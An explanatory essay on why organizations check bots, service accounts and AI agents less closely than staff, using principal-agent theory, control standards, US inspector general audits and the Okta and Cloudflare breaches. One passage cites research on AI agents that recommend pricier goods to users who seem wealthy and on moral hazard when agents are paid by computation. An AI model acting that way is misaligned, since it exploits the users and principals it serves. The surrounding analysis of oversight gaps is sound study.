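# Why Organizations Scrutinize Automated Systems Less Than Human Staff

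## What it means to scrutinize a person or a program

Organizations check their staff at nearly every stage of employment. They screen applicants, give new hires limited permissions, supervise and appraise their work, investigate mistakes, and close their accounts on the last day. Software now does much of the same work, often with equal or greater access to money and records, and it can run for years without anyone asking whether it still should. It is not obvious why organizations should check a job less closely when a program does it.

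Take the paying of invoices. A clerk opens each supplier's bill, finds the purchase order it refers to, compares quantities and prices, and releases the payment if they agree. Suppose the company then gives the job to a software robot. Robotic process automation (RPA) is rule-following software that operates other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. The bot copies the invoice number from one window into another and clicks "approve" when two amounts match. It signs in through a service account, which is a login that a program uses instead of a person, often with broad access. Its rules can branch, but it does not learn from data or adapt over time, according to the definition in COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). (COSO is a private body, sponsored by five US accounting and auditing associations, that publishes guidance on how organizations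 should control their own operations.)

A few years later the company replaces the bot with an AI agent, which is built on an AI model and uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent can process a bill in a layout nobody programmed it for, work out which order a vague description refers to, and email the supplier about a discrepancy before paying. The company still pays the same amounts from the same bank account.

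### Six kinds of check

Scrutiny of a person or a program has six parts, given here roughly in the order they occur. Before entry, the organization checks whether the person or program should be allowed to start. It limits which records they may use and how much they may spend. It supervises the work as it happens, and periodically reviews whether the work is good enough and whether the access is still justified. After an error, it investigates what went wrong and who is accountable. Finally, it removes access when the person leaves or the program is retired.

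Much of this exists as written rules. US federal agencies follow the "Green Book", GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which comes from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. For screening, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organizations give every position a risk rating and set screening criteria for whoever fills it. The rating reflects the damage that misconduct in the post could do, as grokify's *PS*, an unofficial copy of the personnel controls, sets out. For the clerk and for an ordinary program such as the RPA bot, the six parts usually look something like this:

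| Part of scrutiny | The clerk | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before entry | Interview, references, and screening that gets stricter with the risk of the post | Testing and formal approval before anyone puts it into use |
| Limits on authority | A payment limit; a second person approves large sums; nobody both enters and approves a bill | Permissions on its service account; different people design, test and install it |
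| Supervision during work | A manager who assigns the work, watches it and corrects it | Automatic alerts for outages, breaches and irregular activity |
| Periodic review | Appraisals; a manager confirms that the access still fits the job | Security updates, scans for weaknesses, confirmation that the program has not changed |
| Investigation after error | Questions to the clerk, then retraining or discipline; referral to investigators if fraud looks likely | Diagnosis of the fault, then a fix that goes through testing like any other change |
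| Removal of access at exit | A resignation or transfer prompts someone to close or change the accounts | Someone has to decide to retire the program, and then remember its account |

Most entries in the software column concern whether the program works and whether anyone has tampered with it. The clerk's column also covers whether the clerk is behaving properly and should still have their authority.

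On paper, that second kind of check applies to programs too. GAO tells managers to review system credentials and access rights regularly for "continued appropriateness", with no exception for machines, and a draft of NIST's security-control catalogue lists "service" among the types of account that an organization has to manage. But both also tie action to staffing changes, which a bot never goes through. GAO wants access rights updated promptly when employees change jobs or leave, and NIST wants account management aligned with the termination and transfer of personnel.

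### Why employers watch their staff

The standard explanation comes from principal-agent theory, the economic study of what happens when one party (the principal) has another (the agent) act on its behalf. This use of "agent" predates AI and means the one who does the work. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, formulated the problem in a way economists still use.

The agent chooses an action *a*, which the principal cannot see. That action and a random factor θ together produce a payoff *x*, which the principal can see. The agent's utility is U(w) − V(a), where U(w) is the value of the wage and V(a) is the burden of effort, which grows with *a*. So the principal would like more effort than the agent would freely give. The principal chooses a pay rule s(x) to maximize its own expected utility, subject to two constraints. The agent must expect to do well enough to take the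 job, and *a* must be the action the agent would choose under that pay rule. The second constraint is needed only because the principal cannot see *a*; if it could, it would specify the right action and penalize any other.

With the action hidden, the best pay rule satisfies

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here G′ and U′ are the marginal utilities of the principal and the agent, f(x, a) is the probability density of the payoff given the action, fₐ is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises, and λ and μ are the multipliers on the two constraints. The ratio fₐ/f measures how strongly a result points to more or less effort. The agent receives a bonus for a good result and a penalty for a bad one, even though luck may have caused either. This exposes a risk-averse agent to risk, so the arrangement is worse overall than one in which the principal could observe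 the agent's action directly.

Holmström's example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine is expected to run before it breaks down. When the employer can observe his effort, the best contract pays a flat wage and the repairman supplies one unit of effort. If the employer can observe only the time to breakdown, effort drops to half a unit and the measure of joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Perfect monitoring could therefore be worth at most 3/16 in this example.

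Holmström called monitoring the "natural remedy", but noted that full observation is usually impossible or too expensive. Employers therefore rely on imperfect signals, including supervision. He showed that an extra signal has value if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the payoff already reveals. Holmström (2016) restates this result as the informativeness principle in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. For example, a company can see that a clerk's payments went out on time, but not whether the clerk compared the quantities before approving the bills. A supervisor who pulls ten files and repeats the comparison gets that kind of additional signal.

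Holmström stresses in the lecture that "effort" need not mean physical exertion; the model also covers a doctor treating a patient or a chief executive serving a board. Besides slacking, staff may commit fraud. GAO lists three factors that are often present when fraud occurs, all of which a clerk can have: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person rationalize it.

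Under this model, most of the case for monitoring an RPA bot disappears. In a footnote, Holmström considers an agent for whom effort is no burden up to some limit, and finds that the principal then gets the ideal outcome with no incentive problem. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise found no gain from monitoring when the agent is indifferent to risk, or when no uncertainty remains afterwards about how the action produced the payoff. A bot does not tire, and nobody can bribe it. Of GAO's three fraud factors, only opportunity remains, and only for people who can alter the bot or use its login.

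Theory gives an organization a respectable reason to check the bot less for carelessness, but carelessness is only one reason to check. Rules can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a supplier changes how it bills, and a bot will apply them either way. A supervisor who checks the clerk's files for carelessness will also tend to notice a bad rule. If the organization drops the check because bots are not careless, it also loses this chance to notice bad rules.

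The theory fits AI agents less well, and several papers from 2026 try to extend it to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent acts on material its principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and that the principal sees the resulting orders but not the steps behind them. Giving the agent more rights to act saves review time but increases the loss when its actions go wrong. The seller can also introduce a conflict of interest. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses the moral hazard that arises when the customer pays for an agent by the amount of computation it uses. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) doesn't assume that the agent has intentions, and defines a case in which an agent recommends more expensive goods to users whose data suggest wealth, though no user asked for that. Because these papers offer models and definitions, they show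 that monitoring an invoice agent could be worthwhile even if the agent wants nothing, but not how often it is.

### How organizations check software

People who run software have traditionally had different worries, mainly that a program has a fault, that someone will change it for the worse, or that it will stop. GAO says automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. It requires managers to keep untested and unauthorized systems out of use. After release, every change needs authorization, documentation, testing and independent review. Managers must also monitor performance against a baseline, patch weaknesses and keep a recovery plan for outages.

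PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, takes this reasoning furthest by permitting a strategy called benchmarking. Suppose an accounting system blocks payment of any invoice without a matching purchase order, and the auditor tested that block last year. This year the auditor may rely on it without repeating the test, provided that the program has not changed and that the auditor continues to test the controls over program changes, access and computer operations and finds them effective. The justification is that fully automated controls do not generally break down through human failure. By contrast, an employer would be unlikely to skip a clerk's appraisal this year just because the same clerk was appraised last year.

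The board also describes cases where this reasoning fails. An unchanged program may depend on a table of rates that somebody has changed. A control written for positive amounts stops working once credits appear in the file. Auditors therefore have to re-establish the baseline after a period that depends on the circumstances. The rule is good evidence of how the profession thinks about software but weaker evidence of how companies behave, since it governs an outside auditor's annual tests, not a company's daily supervision of its bots.

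All of this assumes that the same program will do the same thing tomorrow. That is roughly true of RPA, which COSO covers in separate guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (2024). For generative AI, COSO assumes the opposite. Outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong even when worded confidently, and models, prompts and data change often, so COSO advises organizations to treat each output as a claim that needs validation. Its worked example is a tool that reads amounts and line items from suppliers' invoices. COSO recommends an owner for the tool in accounts payable, human review for new invoice templates, and a monthly sample to measure accuracy. These controls are close to how a manager would treat a new clerk, but companies may or may not adopt them.

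Limits on authority are even harder to carry over from people to programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions that a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

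### The claim and how to test it

The claim is that organizations review the conduct and authority of a running program less than they would review those of a person doing the same work with the same access. It applies only after release. Before then, an organization may test a program heavily, and may well examine it more closely than it would a person it was about to hire. The claim is also purely descriptive. A bot that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk may deserve less review, and deciding whether it gets too little would take figures on errors and losses as well as on checks.

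The best evidence for the claim would be a before-and-after case inside one company. If managers sampled the clerk's payments every month and confirmed the clerk's access every year, then gave the job to a bot and stopped doing both, the claim would hold there. Audits that found machine accounts with no owner would also support it, as long as the same audits found staff accounts in better order. The claim would fail wherever a regulator requires continuing review of software after release and asks for nothing comparable from staff. It would also fail at a company that ran a second automatic check on every payment the bot made while sampling one in fifty of the clerk's.

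Whether an organization monitors a program's uptime should carry little weight in judging how closely it scrutinizes the program. If a fraudster persuades someone to change a supplier's bank details, a payment bot will pay the wrong account on schedule, and the uptime dashboard will show no fault.

A fair comparison of staff and software should also match the task, the access and the money at stake. It should use actual practice for both, because comparing written policy for staff with observed practice for software would make the scrutiny of staff look stricter than it is. It should also include the scrutiny of software that falls on the people around it, such as when a colleague has to approve a developer's change.

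The comparison also depends on whether scrutiny is measured per worker or per payment. Suppose the clerk pays 1,000 invoices a month, the bot pays 100,000, and a supervisor rechecks 20 from each. Both get the same scrutiny per worker, but the bot gets a hundredth as much per payment. If both mishandle 1 percent of invoices, each sample has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, even though the clerk makes 10 bad payments a month and the bot makes 1,000. The bot's errors may share a single cause, however, so catching one would let the company find and correct them all, whereas the clerk's 10 may be unrelated.

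## Why service accounts escape the checks applied to staff

Companies run checks on staff when they join, transfer or resign. A service account, such as the one used by a bot that pays invoices, goes through none of these events, so the checks never start unless somebody has built another way to trigger them. As a result, a company can end up reviewing the bot less closely than a clerk doing the same job, without anyone having decided to.

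### How a service account outlives its checks

When the company hired the clerk, the personnel department opened a record with a job title, a manager and a start date, and the clerk's login depends on that record. Suppose a developer sets up the bot in 2021. The developer requests or creates a login for it, with a name like "svc-invoices". That login has no manager and no record in the personnel system.

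Written policy may still cover service accounts. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for immigration benefits, required an annual review of every service account, according to *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

The developer next decides what the account may do. People complain if the bot fails on its first night because it lacks a permission, but nobody notices if it has ten it doesn't need. Organizations often let machines keep broad rights so that operations keep running, according to a 2026 survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* summarizes. Respondents said that people also often keep more access than their roles require. But when the clerk moves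 to another department, a manager at least has a reason to review the clerk's access.

Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, typically a code on a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. A bot that runs overnight has no phone and nobody to answer the prompt. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) accordingly recommends multi-factor login for people only. For non-human identities, a term that covers any credentialed account or key used by software, it recommends an inventory and credentials that expire quickly. Organizations can also block "interactive logon" so that no person can sign in to the account by hand. Without that block, someone can use the bot's permissions and the log will name only the bot.

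In 2023 the developer resigns. When someone resigned from USCIS, their supervisor was supposed to tell an exit clearance officer, the officer was to file a ticket with the departure date, and the service desk was to close the person's access. "svc-invoices" is not in the developer's name, so the ticket won't cover it unless someone thinks to add it. Closing the account would be wrong anyway, because the invoices still need paying. It needs a new owner, and the exit process that the auditors describe has no step for appointing one.

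USCIS also had a fallback that automatically disabled accounts after 30 days without use. This works fairly well for staff who leave, since most of them stop logging in. But a bot that logs in every night never triggers it, even if nobody needs its work anymore.

Credential rotation means replacing passwords and keys on a schedule, so that a stolen one stops working. For a clerk, this is a minor nuisance, and the worst likely outcome is a call to the help desk. For a bot that makes payments, someone has to change the password in the company's directory and in every script and settings file that holds a copy. The bot's developer may have been the only person who knew where the copies were. If a new administrator misses one, payments stop and the administrator is clearly to blame, whereas an old password causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it.

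Microsoft's "managed" service accounts solve part of this problem because their passwords change automatically and they can't be used for interactive logon. USCIS used them where it could, but told the auditors that some of its accounts were outside Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores accounts and permissions, and that converting those would have been a significant financial burden.

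### People and machines in one audit

The USCIS audit is the best available evidence for comparing staff accounts with service accounts, because the same auditors examined both at the same agency between May 2021 and February 2022.

| Accounts | What the rules required | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| People who left | Access closed immediately, with a target of 24 hours | 98 of 297 sampled leavers kept access for longer, 48 of them for at least 22 days |
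| People who changed offices | Review of access on transfer | No formal tracking of 864 transfers |
| Privileged staff, such as server administrators | Review every year | 599 people had missed it, 143 of them for at least nine years |
| Service accounts: review | Review every year | 84 of 112 tested had missed it, 8 of them for over five years |
| Service accounts: passwords | New password every year | 653 had passwords over a year old, 338 of them over five years |
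| Service accounts: sign-in by people | Prohibited | 738 accounts allowed it |

Much of this has an ordinary administrative cause. USCIS used a system called myAccess for its yearly access recertification, in which supervisors confirm that each user still needs access. When the agency introduced myAccess in 2018, it could not include every function at once, and the system could recertify ordinary users but not privileged staff or service accounts. USCIS set up no manual process for recertifying privileged staff instead.

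The missing function can't be the whole explanation. An administrator whose last review was at least nine years before the audit had already gone about five years without one when myAccess arrived. The eight most neglected service accounts had also missed reviews before 2018. The new system automated the review of ordinary staff but did not close this older gap.

The lack of a personnel record also cannot explain most of what went wrong. Privileged staff have personnel records and supervisors, yet their accounts missed reviews about as often as service accounts did. Roughly four in five privileged staff accounts had missed their annual review, compared with three in four of the service accounts tested, and the longest lapses the auditors reported were for people's accounts. The four-in-five figure is based on USCIS's count of 737 privileged accounts in April 2022, with one account per privileged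 employee. It is approximate because the agency made that count some months after the auditors did their work.

So the divide at USCIS was between ordinary staff accounts, which had the better result, and all other accounts. That better result rests partly on the agency's word. USCIS told the auditors that myAccess recertified all its non-privileged accounts, and the auditors published no test of that statement.

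A third of departing staff also kept their access too long. In 83 of the 98 late cases, notice of the departure reached the service desk late, contained errors or never arrived. When the desk got proper notice, it generally closed accounts on time. The control on staff was fragile too, because it relied on busy managers to send that notice. But the 30-day backstop limited the damage in most cases, as long as the former employee did not keep logging in, whereas a service account with a five-year-old password had no such limit.

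The lack of an owner mattered more once USCIS began fixing its problems. By April 2022, five months before the audit came out, the agency had confirmed that all its privileged accounts were recertified. It scheduled the service accounts for the following fiscal year. It planned to send each service account's owner a yearly reminder to change old passwords, but in response to a different recommendation, it promised to identify the appropriate owner and purpose of each account. Both tasks had the same estimated completion date, June 30, 2023. Supervisors can vouch for administrators within weeks, but someone has to identify a program's owner before anyone can vouch for it.

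One highly privileged service account was also exposed because 61 people who didn't need access to it could reset its password. An attacker who compromised any of those people's accounts could have taken it over. USCIS said the 61 had inherited the permission by mistake and didn't know they had it. Such an error doesn't show up in anyone's daily work, so it can easily go unnoticed until someone deliberately lists who can reach the account.

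The auditors do not explain how they chose the 112 service accounts, so the three-in-four result may not hold for the rest of the agency. They also do not say how many service accounts the agency has, so readers cannot convert the 653 old passwords into a rate to compare with the one-in-three figure for leavers.

### The same weakness in other agencies

Four years later, the inspector general found a far larger version of the password-reset mistake at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). All of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could have changed passwords, altered security settings, or taken over accounts that held sensitive data. CBP blamed human error, among other things, and said it had trouble tracking how access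 changed over time. It has since revoked the excess privileges, and a scan for similar errors found none.

The explanation resembles the one at USCIS. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CBP's access management system did not cover all its applications, which limited the agency's view of privileged and service accounts. CBP could not identify every privileged account on its network or show that the required reviews had taken place. Its handling of staff accounts was mediocre, but auditors could at least measure it. After people left, CBP failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the employee accounts the auditors sampled and 15 percent of the contractor accounts they identified. Among employees who changed positions, 17 percent kept access they no longer needed. One severely overexposed service account shows how serious a single unnoticed error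 can become, but not how many of CBP's other service accounts were in poor order.

Staff access controls look worse elsewhere in the department. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 159 of 190 leavers still had access after their last day, and 25 of those accounts stayed open for at least 45 days, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023). ICE also failed to meet the requirements for monitoring who could use its service accounts. The inspector general's joint summary, published by HSToday, lists both weaknesses at USCIS, ICE and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Transportation Security Administration did not conduct annual access reviews, according to *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026). It has since introduced monthly reviews.

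An organization that reviews neither its staff nor its software is treating them the same. These agencies also share a parent department, an auditor and much of their policy, so their five bad audits are weaker evidence about organizations in general than bad audits at five unrelated organizations would be.

A case from outside the department comes closer to a deliberate double standard. The Department of Commerce OIG's *NOAA Inadequately Managed Its Active Directories That Support Critical Missions* (2022) examined three Active Directories at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and oceans agency. Commerce policy required a new password every 90 days, but the audit found 356 service accounts and 102 user accounts with passwords that never expired.

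The settings on the user accounts were mistakes, and NOAA promptly made plans to correct them. It had exempted the service accounts on purpose, because they supported critical operations. An exemption may well be sensible for a program that issues storm warnings, and the auditors accepted that some of these passwords could not change regularly. They asked NOAA for compensating controls, meaning other protections to make up for the missing one. NOAA had no uniform policy requiring any, so each office did what it thought best. The fisheries service, which had 336 of the 356 accounts, planned to use long passphrases.

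### What the surveys add

Evidence about private companies comes mostly from surveys. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of security professionals, only 8 percent of organizations replaced more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59 percent replaced fewer than half (Greene, 2026, *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that the survey had over 500 respondents and found that organizations didn't replace credentials because they feared breaking service accounts.

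SANS also states the result as 92 percent of organizations failing to rotate machine credentials every 90 days. That overstates the problem, because it includes organizations that replace most of their credentials on time and the 15 percent that don't know their rate. If the categories don't overlap, about 18 percent of organizations replace between half and three-quarters of their credentials on time. The 15 percent may be more relevant here, since a security team that doesn't know its rate can hardly be supervising credential rotation.

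Sophos surveyed a much larger sample of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, at organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees. It found that 34 percent rotate or audit their service accounts and other non-human identities at least weekly, and 72 percent do so at least quarterly. This is consistent with the SANS findings, because a company can audit its accounts every quarter without changing most of their passwords. None of the five routine tasks that Sophos asked about was a review of employees' access, so the results don't show whether the same companies manage their staff accounts any better.

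Sophos asked the 510 organizations that had failed to stop their most serious identity attack why it had succeeded, and let them choose several causes. Sixty percent cited weak management of human accounts, and 41 percent cited weak management of non-human ones. The 60 percent combines separate answers about employees and about suppliers or contractors, and employees alone account for 39 percent, roughly the same as non-human accounts. Sophos put the 41 percent among its key findings and reported the 60 percent later in the document.

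The funding of this research is a reason for caution. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both sell identity security and benefit when customers worry about accounts they have lost track of. Sponsors also funded the SANS survey, though SANS says they had no role in its design, data collection or analysis. The audits were not done to sell products, and like the surveys, they show that old machine passwords are common. They offer much less support for the idea that machine accounts are the main way attackers get in.

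Palo Alto Networks also reports 109 machine identities for every human one, and Sophos mentions ratios above 100 to 1 at some organizations. Taken literally, the 109-to-1 ratio would mean that a manager who confirms the access of ten employees each year would also have to confirm that of 1,090 machine identities, far too many to review by hand.

But an identity does not always correspond to a worker. Sophos counts sensors and cameras as non-human identities, though they don't need appraisals as staff do. Palo Alto's respondents expected human identities to grow by 56 percent, almost certainly more than they expected their workforces to grow. And if machine identities outnumber people by a hundred to one and their poor management contributes to about as many breaches, the average machine identity is far less dangerous than the average employee account. Less scrutiny of each one could then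 be reasonable, provided that an organization can identify the few that would cause serious harm if misused, such as the account CBP had left open to everyone.

Managers may not see the problem. In the Palo Alto survey, executives tended to believe that their companies enforced least privilege, because they were thinking mainly of people. Security practitioners disagreed, and more than half of participants said they couldn't consistently enforce least privilege for service accounts.

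### Two breaches through machine credentials

Attackers also use forgotten staff accounts. The NOAA auditors cite the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which exploited an inactive user account. But two linked breaches from 2023 help show which checks on a service account matter in practice, because both victims explained in some detail what they had missed.

Okta sells login services to other companies. Intruders had access to its customer support case system for several weeks from late September 2023 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). They got in through a service account that could view and update those cases (TechRadar, *Okta says a single employee using a personal device and email account*). An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved to that profile. Okta said in a statement that someone had then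 most likely compromised the employee's Google account or personal device (quoted in SecurityWeek, *Okta Hack Blamed on Employee Using Personal Google Account on Company Laptop*).

The most helpful check would probably have been a block on people signing in by hand, which 738 accounts at USCIS lacked. If only a program can use an account, an employee has little reason to type its password into a browser, and a thief has less use for the password. Okta also failed to spot the suspicious downloads in its own logs for 14 days while it was already investigating. It first said the breach affected fewer than 1 percent of its roughly 18,000 customers, but in November it said the attackers had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users.

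One affected customer was Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. On October 18, the attackers used a token stolen from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems and compromised two employee accounts. Cloudflare wrote at the time that it had contained the incident, which it had detected more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

The theft from Okta had also exposed thousands of other credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget, it missed one service token and three service accounts. In November the attackers came back and used them. Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes how they reached an internal Atlassian server and read some documentation, then tried and failed to get into a console server connected to a São Paulo data center that was not yet in use. Cloudflare cut them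 off on November 24, more than five weeks after the first intrusion, and called the operational impact extremely limited.

Cloudflare had not replaced the four credentials because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials*. One carried administrator rights in the software Cloudflare used to track its work, and another opened its source code system. Believing they were unused was an odd reason to keep them, since Cloudflare could have deleted unused credentials without breaking anything. Under recertification, a named owner would have been asked about each credential and could have either said what it was for or agreed to remove it. The four missed credentials were enough for the attackers, even though Cloudflare had replaced nearly all of the thousands on its list, a far better record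 than that of any agency in the audits.

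## Software robots in clerical work and the reviews that were dropped

USCIS missed reviews of its service accounts partly because no system prompted anyone to do them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, was better placed because it had a security policy written specifically for its software robots, with three kinds of regular review. But GSA carried out none of them as required, and it removed them from the policy while auditors were examining the program.

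The case is a useful test because an RPA bot is about as close to a clerk as software gets.

### How a bot does a clerk's work

The CIO Council's *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies* describes RPA bots as "mimicking user interactions". Because they work this way, nobody has to alter the underlying systems, which makes bots quick and fairly cheap to build.

GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), the revised bot policy, describes how the agency builds a bot. Staff who know the task go through it with a developer, who turns the steps into a script. The project team films the bot at work, with a voice-over explaining its actions, a requirement few clerks face before they start work. A security officer reviews the film and the documents before the bot goes live. If the bot meets any of the agency's risk criteria, it also needs approval from a more senior security manager and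 from the owner of every system it will use.

After that, supervision depends on the kind of bot. An attended bot works alongside an employee, called its custodian, who starts it. The bot uses the custodian's username and password. An unattended bot runs on a server without anyone present. It has its own account, which GSA calls a "non-person entity", and a password vault changes the password frequently. Several unattended bots may share one account if they need the same permissions. Under the guide, unattended bots have no custodian, but they still have an owner on the business side, and administrators look after the platform they run on.

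Agencies have a good reason to want unattended bots, because much of a bot's benefit comes from running without a supervisor. Federal News Network reported that unattended bots can run 24 hours a day, whereas employees on shift can supervise a bot for only eight.

GSA views bots as "regular users" of its network and applications. If a clerk's permissions allow changes to a supplier's bank details, a bot with the same permissions can make them far faster. If the bot uses its custodian's login, an application may also log the bot's actions under the custodian's name, making it harder to tell which of them acted.

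### Three reviews that nobody carried out

By December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and had retired another 24. In *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the agency's inspector general, its independent watchdog, examined whether GSA was following its own security rules for the bots.

| Review | Purpose | What happened | What the 2023 policy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
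| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot reads, writes or moves more data than it should | The program never developed the ability to do it | Developers of unattended bots describe the expected behavior "where possible and practical" |
| Weekly log review | Let custodians find errors in a bot's logic or processing | Custodians never had access to the logs | Nothing |
| Annual review | Decide whether each bot should keep running | The program did not complete the reviews | A yearly check of the bot's privacy paperwork, plus a new review when the whole platform's authorization expires |

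Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic and should never have been included. That is plausible for the weekly reviews, which would have totaled more than 6,000 a year for 119 bots. It is a weaker excuse for the annual reviews, which would have averaged two or three a week. Nor does the time required explain why the log reviews failed, since custodians could not have done even one. Any manager who asked to see a completed review would have discovered this.

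GSA published the revised policy in February 2023, four months into the audit. In the version history, it explained the changes as bringing the guide into line with current practice, which is true in a sense, but did not mention that it had dropped the reviews. Developers still describe a bot's expected behavior, including its normal running time and the average number of files it reads and writes, but nobody has to compare those figures with what the bot actually does.

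The same happened with a requirement about security plans. Each of GSA's IT systems has a plan describing how the agency protects it, and the bot policy required that plan to list the bots using the system and the data they move. The auditors picked 20 bots and read the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. None of the plans met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots at all. The auditors chose the bots by judgment, so they did not project the result to all 21 systems that bots use. But even if the other five plans met the requirement, about three-quarters of the 21 did not.

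When GSA learned of the problem, it turned the requirement into "suggested actions". The bot program's security officials, who were best placed to know which bots used which systems, said that getting other teams' plans updated was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority.

### People who kept access to retired bots

The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, and 55 of them kept their access for longer than 14 days, the limit the auditors took from GSA's access policy. Two custodians of a bot that handled social security numbers kept their access for over four months, and seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight people still had access when the auditors checked, and managers then removed it promptly. Thirteen developers had also worked on the retired bots, and the program's director said GSA had not removed their access to any of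 those bots or the associated systems.

The director said that no one had considered how to retire bots when the program was set up. An ordinary exit process might have caught the accounts if the people who held them had resigned. But only the bot had gone out of service, and no procedure called for checking anyone's permissions when that happened.

In June 2023 the program set a 30-day deadline for removing custodians' access once GSA no longer needed a bot. The new process did not cover developers, and nobody had added it to the bot policy.

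### What management disputed and what changed

GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed part of the finding, a warning that a bot could wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. They said that their controls made this "technically impossible". The auditors answered that the warning was background. They had based it on *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide from the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network that GSA had founded. The audit describes no case of a GSA bot damaging records, but without baseline monitoring or log reviews, GSA had fewer ways to find one.

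Management had a better point about the 14 days. GSA's access policy sets that period for notifying account managers that someone no longer needs an account, not for removing the access, so "55 of 56" is a harsher figure than the policy strictly supports. Management added that it disables retired bots promptly, which reduces the risk. These points do little to excuse delays of four and ten months, and management acknowledged that its practices should improve. It also promised to restore the requirement on security plans.

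The same inspector general had already examined whether the bots were worth having. GSA had stated in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 work hours a year. An audit in November 2023 found that GSA had not verified those hours with the people who used the bots and had not tracked what the bots cost. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that the finance office had acted on both of the audit's recommendations and that no further action was needed.

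GSA has been slower to carry out the security recommendations. In April 2026, GSA OIG still listed four of the seven as open, including those to assess whether the monitoring of bots is effective and to make sure that people follow the policy. The recommendation to create a process for removing access to retired bots is no longer on the list. GSA settled how to count the hours its bots save before it settled how to monitor them. However, the savings audit came eight months earlier and its recommendations required less, so the difference does not show that GSA cares more about savings than about errors.

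### Bots that existed only on paper

The IT office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did not know how many bots were running. In March 2022 it reported 14 in use, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. HUD's Office of Inspector General checked this with the offices meant to be using the bots (*HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective*, 2023). Those offices were using seven distinct bots, which saved about 1,015 hours, or 7 percent of the reported figure. Of the other seven, two had been abandoned without ever being used, three were finished but idle, and two ran as part of a process that HUD had already counted.

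If a department reported 14 clerks but employed only seven, it would probably discover the error from its payroll. Bots draw no salary, so payroll records don't provide that check. HUD's IT office also had no process for measuring what the bots saved once they were running, and relied on estimates that the offices had made at the start. HUD expected one bot to save 2,100 hours a year, about the work of one full-time employee, but it saved only 24 hours.

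The evaluators cited GSA as an example of what RPA could achieve, with a reported 430,000 hours a year, but noted that they had not tested the number. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general found that the agency's earlier, smaller claim was unreliable.

HUD also lost the contractors who had done most of the work on its bots when their contract ended in March 2022. Its own staff had little RPA training and could not properly maintain a bot that stopped working or needed a change. HUD OIG recommended that the department periodically review who could use the RPA system, collect and monitor central logs so that the bots' actions could be audited, and limit each attended bot to the permissions of the employee attending it.

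### When automated errors reach the public

Those audits are about controls and savings. Well-documented public cases in which a bot made a wrong decision or payment are hard to find.

One case comes from Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints and problems in public administration. *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2025) describes a robot that the Danish property assessment agency used in a scheme to repay homeowners who had paid tax on valuations that were too high. After an error message in the repayment system, valuations or tax years wrongly dropped out of the scheme, and homeowners could miss refunds as a result.

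A better-documented Danish case involved an ordinary benefits system rather than RPA, but the work was similar to a clerk's. Danish municipalities used a shared system called KY to apply the "225-hour rule", which reduces welfare payments to people who have not worked that many hours in a year. People with a very limited capacity for work are exempt. DKNyt's *Kommunalt it-system fratager automatisk borgere kontanthjælp* explains how the system reduced some of their payments anyway. A caseworker recorded the exemption with a date. Unless someone had extended the entry by then, the system automatically sent the person an incorrect letter and then reduced the benefit.

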